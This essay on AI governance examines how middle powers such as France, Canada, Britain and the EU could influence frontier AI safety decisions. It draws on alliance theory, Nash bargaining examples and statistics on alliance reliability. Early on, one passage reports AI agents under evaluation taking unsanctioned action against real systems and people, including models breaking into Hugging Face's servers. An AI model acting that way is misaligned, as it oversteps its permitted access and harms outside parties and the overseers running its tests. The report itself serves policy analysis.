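# How middle powers can influence the safety choices of the leading AI states

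## Who the middle powers are and what they want to change

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. These companies and the two governments with authority over them decide how carefully to test a model, when to release it and how fast to build the next one, but the risks affect everyone else too. Writers on AI policy call states that have significant international influence but no such company "middle powers". Many of these states would like a say in the decisions.

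They have grounds for this complaint. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children. Those images can then appear wherever people use the model. Some harm occurs even before release. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. In a breach that month, OpenAI models under test got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is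 the best open model*.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that countries other than the US and China shape how advanced AI affects people's lives once it arrives. It accepts what it describes as the usual view in AI policy, that American and perhaps Chinese policy matters most, only for the development of the technology. The claim about effects is fairly safe, but it is much harder to establish that these other countries can also influence development.

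### An old term and its new meaning

*The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the term "middle power" to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian scholar and diplomat who placed a class of self-sufficient states between great and small ones. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations.

Scholars then disagreed about what makes a state a middle power. Much of the Cold War literature defined middle powers by position, meaning size, power, population and location. Higgott (2026) recalls that he, Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal instead defined them by behaviour, namely working through institutions and building coalitions on particular issues. He now thinks that picture of "good international citizens" was overstated from the start and is out of date, because today's middle powers hedge between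 Washington and Beijing one issue at a time. Patrick finds no agreed definition, threshold or list. In *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice*, De Bhal (2023) asks what governments use the term for, rather than what a middle power essentially is.

The term is narrower in the AI literature. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, applies it to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) defines middle powers as countries that have institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes them as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still want to influence how AI develops. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth requirement because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws contain some of the most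 demanding duties on model providers in the study's sample. They define middle powers by their place in the AI economy, as states with no frontier developer at home but with a market, regional standing or body of rules that gives them some influence over how others deploy their models.

For studying influence, it is better to define middle powers by their position than by their conduct. Patrick thinks an effective middle power needs a problem-solving attitude and visible independence from any patron. But a definition that requires good behaviour excludes states that bargain selfishly or rely on a protector, and these may have the most to bargain with. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) applies a rival term, "technological swing states", to South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that such states can mediate and certify when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities. This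 term has a similar drawback, because "swing" implies freedom to choose sides, and South Korea, which hosts American troops, has less of that freedom than India.

Countries can also matter for reasons other than their markets and rules. The Netherlands matters because a Dutch company makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and other allies matter because they host bases or share intelligence. For the question of who can change frontier AI, a middle power is therefore a state or bloc that controls no frontier AI developer but has a market, technology, alliance or institution that matters to those that do. The European Union qualifies as a bloc. A country with none of these assets does not qualify, however exposed it is to the risks.

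### France, Canada and Britain

Three countries test the words "under its own control".

Schwab and colleagues took their cut-off from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which treats a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fell short. The threshold is not especially high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, dates the first model above it, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025, and projected about thirty by the start of 2027. Comparing a model with the best of its day is a better guide than a fixed number, because a company may cross a fixed number long after the leaders have moved well beyond it.

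On that measure France has moved closer. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, Saillofest (2026) ranked France third in the world because of the model, but found the publicity more spectacular than the engineering. Nolan reports Mistral's own figures, in which Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That ties it with GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open model, and puts it behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9%. Mistral trained Large 4 on a ten-megawatt cluster in France, which its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

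France is therefore still a middle power, though a strong one. If the French government had ordered Mistral to delay Large 4 for a year, the American models ahead of it would still have come out when they did. But France has gained a better outside option, which in bargaining theory means what a party can get if talks fail. A government with a decent domestic model risks less when it annoys the supplier of a better one.

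Canada is further from the frontier and its government is more directly involved. In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars of public money to a stake in Cohere, alongside private investors that include the American chip designer Nvidia (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). A month earlier Cohere had signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Regulators had not yet approved the merger when Potter reported the signing in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026). Cohere plans headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. A shareholding may give Ottawa a voice in how Cohere tests its models, but it gives Ottawa no voice in how OpenAI or Anthropic tests theirs.

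Britain has the reverse problem. Google DeepMind, the frontier developer that makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is based in California. A test based only on the location of a developer's headquarters would exclude Britain from the middle powers. Schwab and colleagues include it, and so does a test based on control, because Alphabet sets DeepMind's budget, makes the final decision on releases and is subject to American law. Parliament could still legislate for DeepMind's staff and offices in London, while France and Canada have no comparable power over any frontier laboratory. The more easily Alphabet could move the work elsewhere, the less influence that power gives Britain.

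### Five safety choices and who makes them

"Safety" covers a good many decisions. Five of them matter most to outsiders, and companies make the larger part of all five.

**Testing before release.** Developers choose which dangers to test for, how long to test and what result would stop a launch. Governments seldom require any of this. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A safety institute such as AISI generally depends on the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

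**Release.** The company decides when to release a model and whether to offer access through its own servers or publish the weights. Its home government can overrule these decisions. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. China has required a security assessment for many public generative AI services since 2023. No middle power can stop a release worldwide in this way. At most, it can keep a model out of its own market.

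**Security of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company decides how well to guard them, or whether to publish them. Stock defends open weights because nobody can cut customers off from a public model. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous, so the decision to publish matters more to other states than most of the company's decisions.

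**Incident reporting.** Governments and companies share this decision. Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report certain serious incidents, though they define the harms differently, and a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses. The company is usually the first to know of an incident, and often the only one. If a test goes wrong without causing serious damage, the law may never require the company to tell anyone outside.

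**The pace of development.** Companies set the pace by deciding how much to spend on computing power and how soon to begin the next training run. Some proposals would give these decisions to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under an executive council. The United States and China would be the council's initial members, and states with "specific leverage over AI development" could be added later. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes a coalition of middle powers that would put pressure on both superpowers without waiting for their consent. Both plans assume that a middle power acting alone has almost no influence on the pace.

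Not every middle power wants stricter choices on all five. Much of the AI policy in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. For many governments, this is more pressing than stricter safety choices. Leicht advises middle powers to build up industries that the AI leaders will need, and to use them to bargain for model access, chips and protection. The Foundation for American Innovation advises them to focus on adopting AI well, since they do not control whether or how it gets built.

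These aims can conflict with safety. A government has limited leverage, which is the ability to change another party's choice by giving or withholding something that party values. If it uses its leverage to get a new model early, it has less left to ask for longer testing, which would also delay the access it bargained for.

### Four routes, and how to recognise influence

Middle powers have four main routes to influence over these choices:

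- **Testing:** a government can become good enough at finding dangerous flaws that developers want its help before a launch.
- **Law:** a state or bloc can make entry to its market conditional on duties that the developer must meet.
- **Supply:** a country that controls a chokepoint, a supply that others need and cannot soon replace, can withhold it or attach terms.
- **Diplomacy:** governments can agree on common rules among themselves and raise the cost of staying outside them.

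Chatham House has much the same list in mind when it argues that power in AI comes from shaping standards, governing access and managing dependencies as well as from technical dominance. That describes what middle powers might do. To find out whether any of it has worked, in the nuclear age or in AI, one has to put the same four questions to each case:

1. What did the weaker state want?
2. What could it offer or withhold?
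3. What did the stronger state, or its developers, then do?
4. What else could explain the change?

Evidence of a government's aims should date from before the outcome, because governments tend to say afterwards that they wanted what they got. Asking what a state offered or threatened helps identify how it might have had influence. A state with nothing to give or withhold may still have persuaded someone, but showing this takes better evidence than the sequence of events. Most claims of influence are hard to defend against other explanations. If a government asks a developer to delay a model and the model comes out two months late, the request may have caused the delay, but so may a bad result in the company's own tests, a shortage of chips or an order from the home government. It helps to know whether companies that received no such request were also late.

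The test undercounts the influence of weaker states. A stronger state sometimes expects an ally to object and changes its plans in advance, which leaves little trace in the record.

Signed declarations, by contrast, leave a plain record but may involve no influence at all. Patrick recounts the G20 summit of November 2025 in Johannesburg, which the United States boycotted. President Trump pressed the other governments not to sign a final declaration, and they issued one anyway. This showed that American pressure has limits, but the United States did not adopt their programme. It was about to take over the chair of the G20 with an agenda at odds with the priorities of poorer countries.

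A signature from the stronger state is harder to interpret. That state may sign because the text requires nothing beyond what it was already doing, or because negotiators weakened the text until it was willing to sign. In both cases the weaker states get a signed document but no additional testing of AI models. Declarations can still have an effect later. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's view that voluntary commitments may develop over time into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. If that happens, it will show in companies' later conduct, such as running a test they would otherwise have skipped or delaying a launch they would otherwise have gone ahead with.

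## What alliance theory says about dependence and bargaining power

Many governments that want to change American decisions on AI are American allies. They rely on the United States for both military protection and AI models, so they cannot put pressure on it over one without considering the other. Political scientists have studied such unequal alliances for decades. They call the stronger state the patron and the weaker one the junior partner, and much of their research is about why the junior partner sometimes gets its way.

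### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gives the standard account of what allies fear from each other. No court can enforce an alliance, so a state has to worry about abandonment, when an ally fails to give the support the state relies on. It also has to worry about entrapment, when an ally draws it into a conflict or risk it would not have chosen. Snyder credited both terms to Michael Mandelbaum, who used them in a 1981 book on nuclear weapons.

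Reducing a state's fear of being drawn into its ally's conflicts tends to increase its fear of being abandoned, and vice versa. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) explains that a state that keeps its distance from its ally's quarrels makes the ally doubt its loyalty. The ally may then look for a more dependable partner. Unconditional support removes the doubt, but the ally then expects help whatever it does and may pick a fight it would otherwise have avoided.

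Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the decade before the First World War, faced both dangers. According to Snyder, Grey understood that Germany felt encircled and that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking it. Grey still did little to reassure Germany, because he feared France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried. In the 1914 crisis, he had to restrain his partners without alienating them and deter Germany without provoking it. His clear warning that Britain would not stay neutral reached Germany too late to affect its decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented the war.

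Snyder identifies four main influences on whether a state supports its ally or holds back. Dependence matters most. A state that could not defend itself alone has more to fear from abandonment than from entrapment, so it usually gives support when its ally asks. The second influence is the wording of the treaty. A precise treaty reduces the fear of abandonment in the cases it covers and gives a state grounds for refusing help in other cases, while a vague one leaves both allies uncertain. Third, allies that have the same dispute with the same enemy have less reason to fear either abandonment or entrapment. The fourth is past behaviour, since a state that let its ally down in the last crisis has a strong reason to support it in the next.

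Suppose that firm support for its patron leaves a junior partner with a 5% risk of abandonment and a 20% risk of entrapment, while loose support leaves it with a 20% risk of abandonment and a 5% risk of entrapment. The expected loss from each policy is the sum of the two risks, each multiplied by the loss it would bring.

| Losses | Firm support | Loose support |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment 60, entrapment 100 | 3 + 20 = 23 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
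| Abandonment 150, entrapment 100 | 7.5 + 20 = 27.5 | 30 + 5 = 35 |

The junior partner does better to keep its distance when abandonment would bring the smaller loss. If it comes to depend more on the patron, so that it would lose 150 if abandoned, it does better to give firm support, even though the patron is no more reliable and no less reckless than before.

The answer also depends on how much the ally's conduct affects the patron's, because firm support gains the ally little if the patron decides for other reasons. If firm support cut the risk of abandonment only from 20% to 15%, the ally would have to fear abandonment three times as much as entrapment for firm support to be worthwhile.

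Snyder's evidence is historical and mostly concerns great powers. The 1984 article compares the European alliances of 1904 to 1914 with NATO in the early 1980s. *Alliance Politics* (1997) examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914, chiefly among Austria, Germany, France and Russia. Those states could all threaten to find another partner, but a country that wants frontier models has far fewer alternatives.

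NATO is the closer comparison. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder when two superpowers dominated, because each would protect its allies for its own reasons. He thought this was why NATO's members quarrelled so persistently, since the Europeans could oppose American policy without much fear that the United States would leave them to the Soviet Union. The United States and China dominate AI in a similar way, so one might expect American allies to feel free to object to how American companies test and release their models.

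### The same two fears in AI

For a middle power, abandonment in AI means losing access to the best models or the chips that run them. Entrapment means sharing the dangers of a race it did not choose, such as a rushed release, stolen weights or a rival's retaliation.

Snyder's reassuring point about superpowers does not apply well to AI access. The United States defended West Germany largely because of that country's location, and it could not keep Soviet forces out without protecting the people who lived there. Supplying an ally with AI models is a separate decision from defending it, and depends on export law and commercial contracts. The June 2026 directive that made Anthropic suspend two models left every defence treaty in force.

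The North Atlantic Treaty does not oblige the United States to supply its allies with AI models. Snyder argued that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over its adversary. If he was right, an ally with no written promise of access should expect to make repeated concessions for it.

Entrapment changes more with AI, because a junior partner can often avoid its patron's war by staying out of it, but distance gives it little protection from a dangerous model that people can use anywhere. Suppose that the race carries a 20% risk of disaster if the junior partner supports its patron and a 19% risk if it does not, because its help speeds the patron up only slightly. The loss from abandonment is still 60, and the risk of abandonment is still 5% under firm support and 20% under loose support. Loose support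 is then the better policy only if a disaster would cost more than 900, which is fifteen times the loss from abandonment.

This partly explains why the proposals for middle powers differ so much. Two governments could agree completely about how alliances work and still choose different strategies because they expect different levels of harm from AI. A government that expects moderate harm has good reason to follow Leicht's advice and bargain for access. If a government thinks superintelligence could end human life, it would put the cost of disaster far above 900, and a coalition against both superpowers starts to look sensible.

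Some of the risk does depend on the ally's own choices. It can decline to host a patron's data centres or military AI systems, or stay out of export controls that might bring retaliation from China. In such cases the original trade-off between abandonment and entrapment still applies.

Most research on entrapment examines the risk that a small ally will drag a great power into war. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which this happened to the United States, though concern for allies and for its own reputation contributed to its entry into several wars. Great powers can also draw in their junior allies. Hungary joined the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, although its leader, János Kádár, had spent the preceding months seeking a compromise. A middle power worried about an AI race is in a position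 somewhat like Kádár's.

Alliance theory applies much better to the United States than to China, whose only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Middle powers that want to change China's choices have to rely mainly on trade, technology and persuasion.

### Where a junior partner's power comes from

A patron can depend on an ally even when it does not need the ally's military help. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, which is the need for another state's military help, from indirect dependence, which is an interest in keeping that state from falling under an enemy's control. Western Europe depended directly on the United States during the Cold War. The United States did not depend on European forces in the same way, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power, which gave the Europeans some leverage. A leading AI state depends indirectly on its allies if it would lose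 a good deal should they turn to its rival for chips, models or data centres.

In a dispute, the side that depends less on the other has more bargaining power. Before 1914, France obtained a firmer commitment from Britain but had to increase its own commitment to Russia to tighten their alliance. Snyder attributes the difference to France needing Britain less than Britain needed France, but needing Russia more than Russia needed France. The comparison is useful because both cases involve the same country in the same period. But inferring which side was more dependent from who won would be circular, so a fair test has to measure dependence before the bargaining starts.

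Albert Hirschman used trade figures to measure dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that one country gains influence over another when it could stop their trade with little loss to itself and the other could not easily find new buyers or suppliers. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Germany hardly needed to threaten Bulgaria, since both governments could see what ending the trade would do. Two similar figures would be useful for AI: the share of a country's computing and software that comes from the patron, and the share of the patron's revenue or essential supply that comes from that country.

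Hirschman later thought he had made dependence seem too inevitable. In a 1978 essay, he pointed out that the smaller country usually gives the relationship far more attention than the larger one does, and may use that attention to reduce its dependence. For example, the Netherlands can follow American debates on chip exports very closely, while few American politicians follow Dutch ones.

A patron's belief that it needs its allies can also give them bargaining power. In "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (*Foreign Policy*, 1971), Robert Keohane argued that American leaders had weakened their own position by treating the anti-communist alliance as indispensable. Once small allies knew that the United States would not let them go, they could ask for more and concede less.

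South Korea had done just that at the end of the Korean War. Its president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice that the United States was negotiating and badly wanted. He had almost no material power over the United States, but he could disrupt the agreement. In June 1953 he nearly wrecked it by releasing some 27,000 prisoners of war, whose fate had been the hardest issue in the talks. The United States signed the armistice in July and a mutual defence treaty with South Korea in October.

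Victor Cha, a political scientist who has studied American alliances in Asia, explains the treaty from the American side. In his account, the United States made separate pacts with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan partly to control them, and in particular to stop Rhee and Chiang Kai-shek from starting wars that the United States would have to fight. Separate pacts gave it more control than a regional alliance would have. The two readings are compatible, since Rhee won a promise of protection while South Korean troops stayed under an American-led command. By the same reasoning, privileged access to a frontier model could be both a concession that an ally has won and a way to control that ally, because an ally whose agencies run on the patron's models has more to lose in a dispute.

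Keeping control over allies also has a downside for the patron. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* describes a choice between keeping allies dependent, which makes them easier to influence, and getting them to pay more, which leaves them better able to act alone. The United States would face the same choice if it wanted its allies to build more of their own computing capacity.

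James Morrow's 1991 model treats an unequal alliance as an exchange in which the weaker state gives up some autonomy and receives security. As the thesis *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type* explains, a state in Morrow's model has security if it can keep the existing arrangements it likes, and autonomy if it is free to try to change the ones it dislikes. Miyaoka applies the model to Japan and finds that it fits the traditional bargain well, in which Japan offered bases and the United States offered forces, but contradicts Japan's more recent behaviour.

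A junior partner in AI might offer sites for data centres, or support for export controls, in return for models and protection. Morrow's exchange helps explain why such a partner would have trouble gaining influence over safety as well. The partner has given up the freedom to pursue changes to the status quo, and changing how its patron develops AI would be such a change.

Small allies sometimes benefit without bargaining. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated joint defence as a public good, meaning that it protects every member no matter who pays for it. They concluded that alliances spend too little overall and that the larger members pay more than their share, and they supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. Safety tests can work the same way. Suppose a set of tests costs 10 to run, and the results are worth 12 to the patron and 3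 to each of ten middle powers. The patron will pay for the tests, and the middle powers will benefit for free. If the results are worth only 8 to the patron, no state will pay for the tests alone, even though the results are worth 30 to the middle powers together, so the middle powers would have to agree on how to share the cost.

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied whole networks rather than pairs of countries. They observed that global finance and communications pass through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. They called the ability to cut others off the chokepoint effect. The United States held the hub in most of their examples, so their argument mainly explains the patron's power. A middle power gains this kind of power only if it has a hub on its territory and the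 laws and officials to control what goes through.

Material strength does not always turn into influence, however. *Arms for influence?* (2023) finds that American arms sales did not give the United States leverage over the buyers, but gave junior partners openings to influence the United States, often to obtain more resources. The article calls this "loyalty coercion" and attributes it to rhetorical and symbolic moves more than to material strength. A patron that has publicly called a country a vital ally will look disloyal if it then refuses a request. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that whoever supplies AI models gets to set the terms. It is weaker evidence that rhetoric can change a safety decision, because sending an ally more weapons is a smaller step for a patron than holding back its own technology.

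### Influence through the patron's own politics

Snyder left domestic politics out of his 1984 article to keep the theory simple, and treated each state as a single rational actor. But no single actor makes American decisions. The president, Congress, agencies and companies often want different things, so an ally that cannot move the government as a whole may still be able to help one side of an argument within it.

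Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995) makes the fullest case that weaker allies can influence a stronger one. He argues that Europeans affected American decisions during the Korean War, the test ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States was economically and militarily supreme within the alliance throughout, so no one would have expected this from resources alone. He identifies three ways the Europeans did it. They appealed to a norm that allies should consult each other in good time, they used domestic pressures as leverage in negotiations, and their officials and private groups formed coalitions with like-minded Americans.

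Each of these could apply to AI. An ally could ask for notice of a release that might endanger it, arguing that allies owe each other consultation. Its ministers could say that their parliament will not let them accept untested models. Its safety institute could work with American officials who already want more testing and give them evidence to support their case.

James, in *Influencing the United States*, updates Keohane's list of tactics and examines them from the junior ally's side. Besides bargaining, he includes lobbying, which may be direct, indirect or through a diaspora, and "bonding", which means building close political and institutional ties. Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* notes that the American system gives foreigners many openings, and describes Israel as the master of using them. In April 2024, the Senate passed a bill with aid for Israel by 79 votes to 18, during mass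 protests in the United States over the war in Gaza. The article adds that every ally uses these openings and that many are nearly as good at it as Israel.

Israel's success probably does not transfer to AI safety. It has had decades to build support, and it usually asks Congress for money and weapons, which American manufacturers are glad to supply. An ally that asked for slower releases would face opposition from American developers, which have their own lobbyists and much closer ties to Congress. Those companies could also ask the US government to press the ally to drop its demands.

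This kind of influence is especially hard to prove, because an ally that backs one side of a debate within the United States may have decided a close contest or merely joined the side that was already winning. Minutes and memoirs can sometimes settle the question, but few are public for recent AI decisions.

### A bargain over 100 units

Many of these arguments depend on how well each side could manage without the other. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties will divide the gains from a deal. In its simplest form, each side first receives the value of what it could get without the deal (its outside option), and the two split the remainder equally.

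Suppose cooperation between a patron and an ally is worth 100 units in all. If *p* is the patron's outside option and *a* is the ally's, the ally gets (100 + *a* − *p*) ÷ 2 and the patron gets the rest.

| Patron's outside option | Ally's outside option | Left to split | Patron gets | Ally gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |

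In the second row, the ally has improved its outside option by 20, perhaps by supporting a decent domestic model. It gets 10 more units from the patron without using that option. In the third row, the patron has found another supplier for what the ally provided, and the ally loses 10 although nothing has changed domestically. A country that relies on a chokepoint for bargaining power therefore needs to monitor its competitors' research.

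The formula depends only on the difference between the two outside options, so the ally can also gain by making the patron's worse. If the ally controlled something the patron badly needed, and could reduce the patron's outside option from 40 to 20 without harming itself, it would again get 45.

A friendlier way for the ally to get a better deal is to make cooperation worth more. If the ally's testing finds flaws that the patron's companies would have missed, the total might rise to 110. With outside options of 40 and 10, the patron would then get 70 and the ally 40. Each is better off by 5, so the patron has no reason to resist. Useful testing is therefore attractive to a country with few threats to make, but it limits what the country can get. The patron welcomes the tests because it benefits from them, and it may stop welcoming them when they begin to delay its launches.

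The equal split holds only if both sides bargain equally well, are equally patient and know what the other could get elsewhere. Economists also disagree about how outside options affect the split. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued for a different rule in 1989 and found support for it in laboratory bargaining experiments. Under their rule, equally patient bargainers divide the 100 units evenly unless one of them could get more than 50 by leaving, in which case that side receives just enough to make it stay. Raising the ally's outside option from 10 to 30 would then make no difference.

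Which rule fits better depends on whether a country can use its alternative during the talks. A ministry that can run its work on Mistral's model during a dispute with an American company is close to Nash's case, because delay hurts it less. If it could use the French model only by giving up American models permanently, the other rule would be more realistic, and a second-rate domestic model would not help it much in negotiations.

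### Why leverage is hard to use

An ally may have something that its patron needs and still be unable to use it as leverage, because a threat that would hurt the ally more than the patron weakens the ally's bargaining position. Suppose that cutting off supplies would reduce the patron's outside option from 40 to 20 and the ally's from 10 to −20. Even if the patron fully believed the threat, Nash's formula would give the ally 30 units, compared with 35 if it had made no threat.

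The patron also has good reason to doubt the ally's threat. When the deadline came, the ally would probably accept whatever the patron was still offering rather than take a loss of 20. Small threats are easier to believe. For example, a government may well delay an export licence for a vital machine by a month, even if it will not stop exports altogether.

Governments can make their threats more convincing by making it harder to back down. Thomas Schelling, quoted in *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, saw this as the purpose of political and diplomatic commitments, which put a state's honour and reputation at risk so that it cannot easily escape them. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a public promise, which political scientists call an audience cost. A law barring untested models from the market is harder to abandon in a private meeting than a minister's statement. Rubin argues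 that a state is less likely to start a reckless war if it expects its ally to refuse to fight. A middle power could likewise announce, early enough for its patron to change its plans, which AI projects it will not host or supply.

The patron's threats have to be credible too. According to The National Interest, a patron's threat to leave is more believable when its resources are strained and it faces domestic pressure to retrench, and the threat carries more weight with allies in greater danger. Rubin notes that President Trump's scepticism about NATO has increased European fears of abandonment since early 2025. Estonia would probably take an American threat to reduce military support more seriously than Portugal would, so it may be more careful about provoking a dispute over AI, even if both countries are equally worried about the models.

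Forming a coalition gives weak states more to withhold, but it also lets each of them sell out the others. Take four allies that would each get 35 units from their patron alone and 45 if they bargained together, for a total of 180. If the patron needs only one of the four to supply it, the coalition collapses as soon as anyone leaves. The patron can then offer one member 50 units in private and give the other three 35 each, for a total of 155. The defector gains 5, the patron saves 25, and the remaining members lose 10 each. Since every member can work this out, each has a reason to seek the private deal first.

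The group member that the patron needs most can demand the most in return for leaving. Cha's account of American alliances in Asia suggests that a patron may prevent such a group from forming by making separate deals from the beginning. Members can protect the group by compensating whichever of them stands to lose most, or by giving up the power to make separate deals, as EU member states have for much of their trade and market regulation. A looser group that relies on good intentions is less protected against separate deals.

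Even an ally with a credible threat and loyal partners has to choose between safety and its other aims. If it wins 45 units instead of 35, the finance and defence ministries will both want some of the extra 10, and voters will notice a new military base sooner than an extra month of testing. Many of the gains from safer models also go to other countries, so on Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, governments will probably use less of their leverage for safety than would be best for all of them together.

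Safety demands do not always compete with a government's other demands. A government that buys access to a model can ask for the test results in the same contract, and a defence ministry may refuse to use a system that has not passed the ministry's own tests.

### What the evidence should show

If these theories are broadly right, the record of the nuclear age and of AI should show the following patterns.

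1. **Need and replacement.** Junior partners should win most when they hold something specific that the patron cannot soon replace, such as a site, a material or a skill. Their influence should decline once the patron finds a substitute, even if relations stay friendly.
2. **Cheap concessions first.** Patrons should give way more often on consultation, testing and reporting than on release or pace, because those changes cost them less. Where a patron accepts an expensive change, there should be evidence of a strong threat or of a powerful domestic group that wanted it too.
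3. **Divided patrons.** Allies should have more success when the patron's own officials or legislators disagree, and little when they are united.
4. **Fear and restraint.** The allies that depend most on a patron should ask for the least on safety. After a sudden loss of access they should comply more at first and then invest in alternatives.
5. **Limited threats.** Delays, conditions and refusals with a legal basis should work better than threats to end the relationship.
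6. **Coalitions under pressure.** Groups of states should hold together when law binds their members or when the patron has little to offer them separately. When a coalition breaks, the first to leave should usually be a member with an attractive private offer.

Persuasion and shared norms are a rival explanation for how weaker states influence their patrons. If states with nothing to offer or withhold regularly won substantial concessions that their patrons' own officials opposed, dependence and outside options would matter much less than these theories imply.

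## What statistical studies of alliances find

A direct test of these predictions would need a record of what weaker allies asked of their patrons and what they got. Political scientists have mostly counted things that are easier to observe, such as wars, military disputes and the terms of treaties. Their studies provide a good deal of evidence about abandonment, less about entrapment, and very little about influence, which is the most important of the three for AI.

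### How often allies keep their promises

The first counts suggested that alliances were unreliable. In 1980 Alan Ned Sabrosky found that they had held up in only 27% of the wars that tested them, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King put the figure at 23%, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of these states had never promised to fight. Some treaties promise only consultation or neutrality, and others promise help only against a particular enemy or in a particular region. Counting only the wars that triggered a specific promise, they found that allies had kept their word 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

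Pakistan's 1971 war with India shows how much the wording of agreements matters when counting broken promises. Pakistan and the United States both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the American promise covered only communist aggression. A count based on membership alone would therefore record a broken promise even though the treaty did not commit the United States to help in this war. Storm argues that the United States still broke a promise, because a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan did commit it to the country's defence.

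In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann applied the same method to a longer period, 1816 to 2003. According to Storm, they found that allies kept their promises in 50% of cases across all alliances and 41% for defence pacts. Storm's figures imply that the rate for defence pacts fell from 61% (36 of 59 cases) before 1945 to 14% (6 of 43) from 1945 on.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) give a newer, higher estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* After updating the data and trying several sets of coding rules, they conclude that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. They too find lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for those alliances.

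| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Specific promises triggered by war | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Alliances invoked by war | About 67% |

### Why the rate fell after 1945

Allies may have become less reliable after 1945, but the method also suits the later period poorly. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a defence promise as kept only if the ally sent at least 1,000 troops to the war or lost at least 100 in battle. Weapons, bases and naval patrols do not count. In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys towards islands that China was shelling, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still code the United States as having broken its promise.

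By this measure, the United States has kept none of its defence commitments since 1945. Storm found that this result rests on only five cases in which the United States had a duty to act. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had promised to defend both sides. The others are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and the war of 1971.

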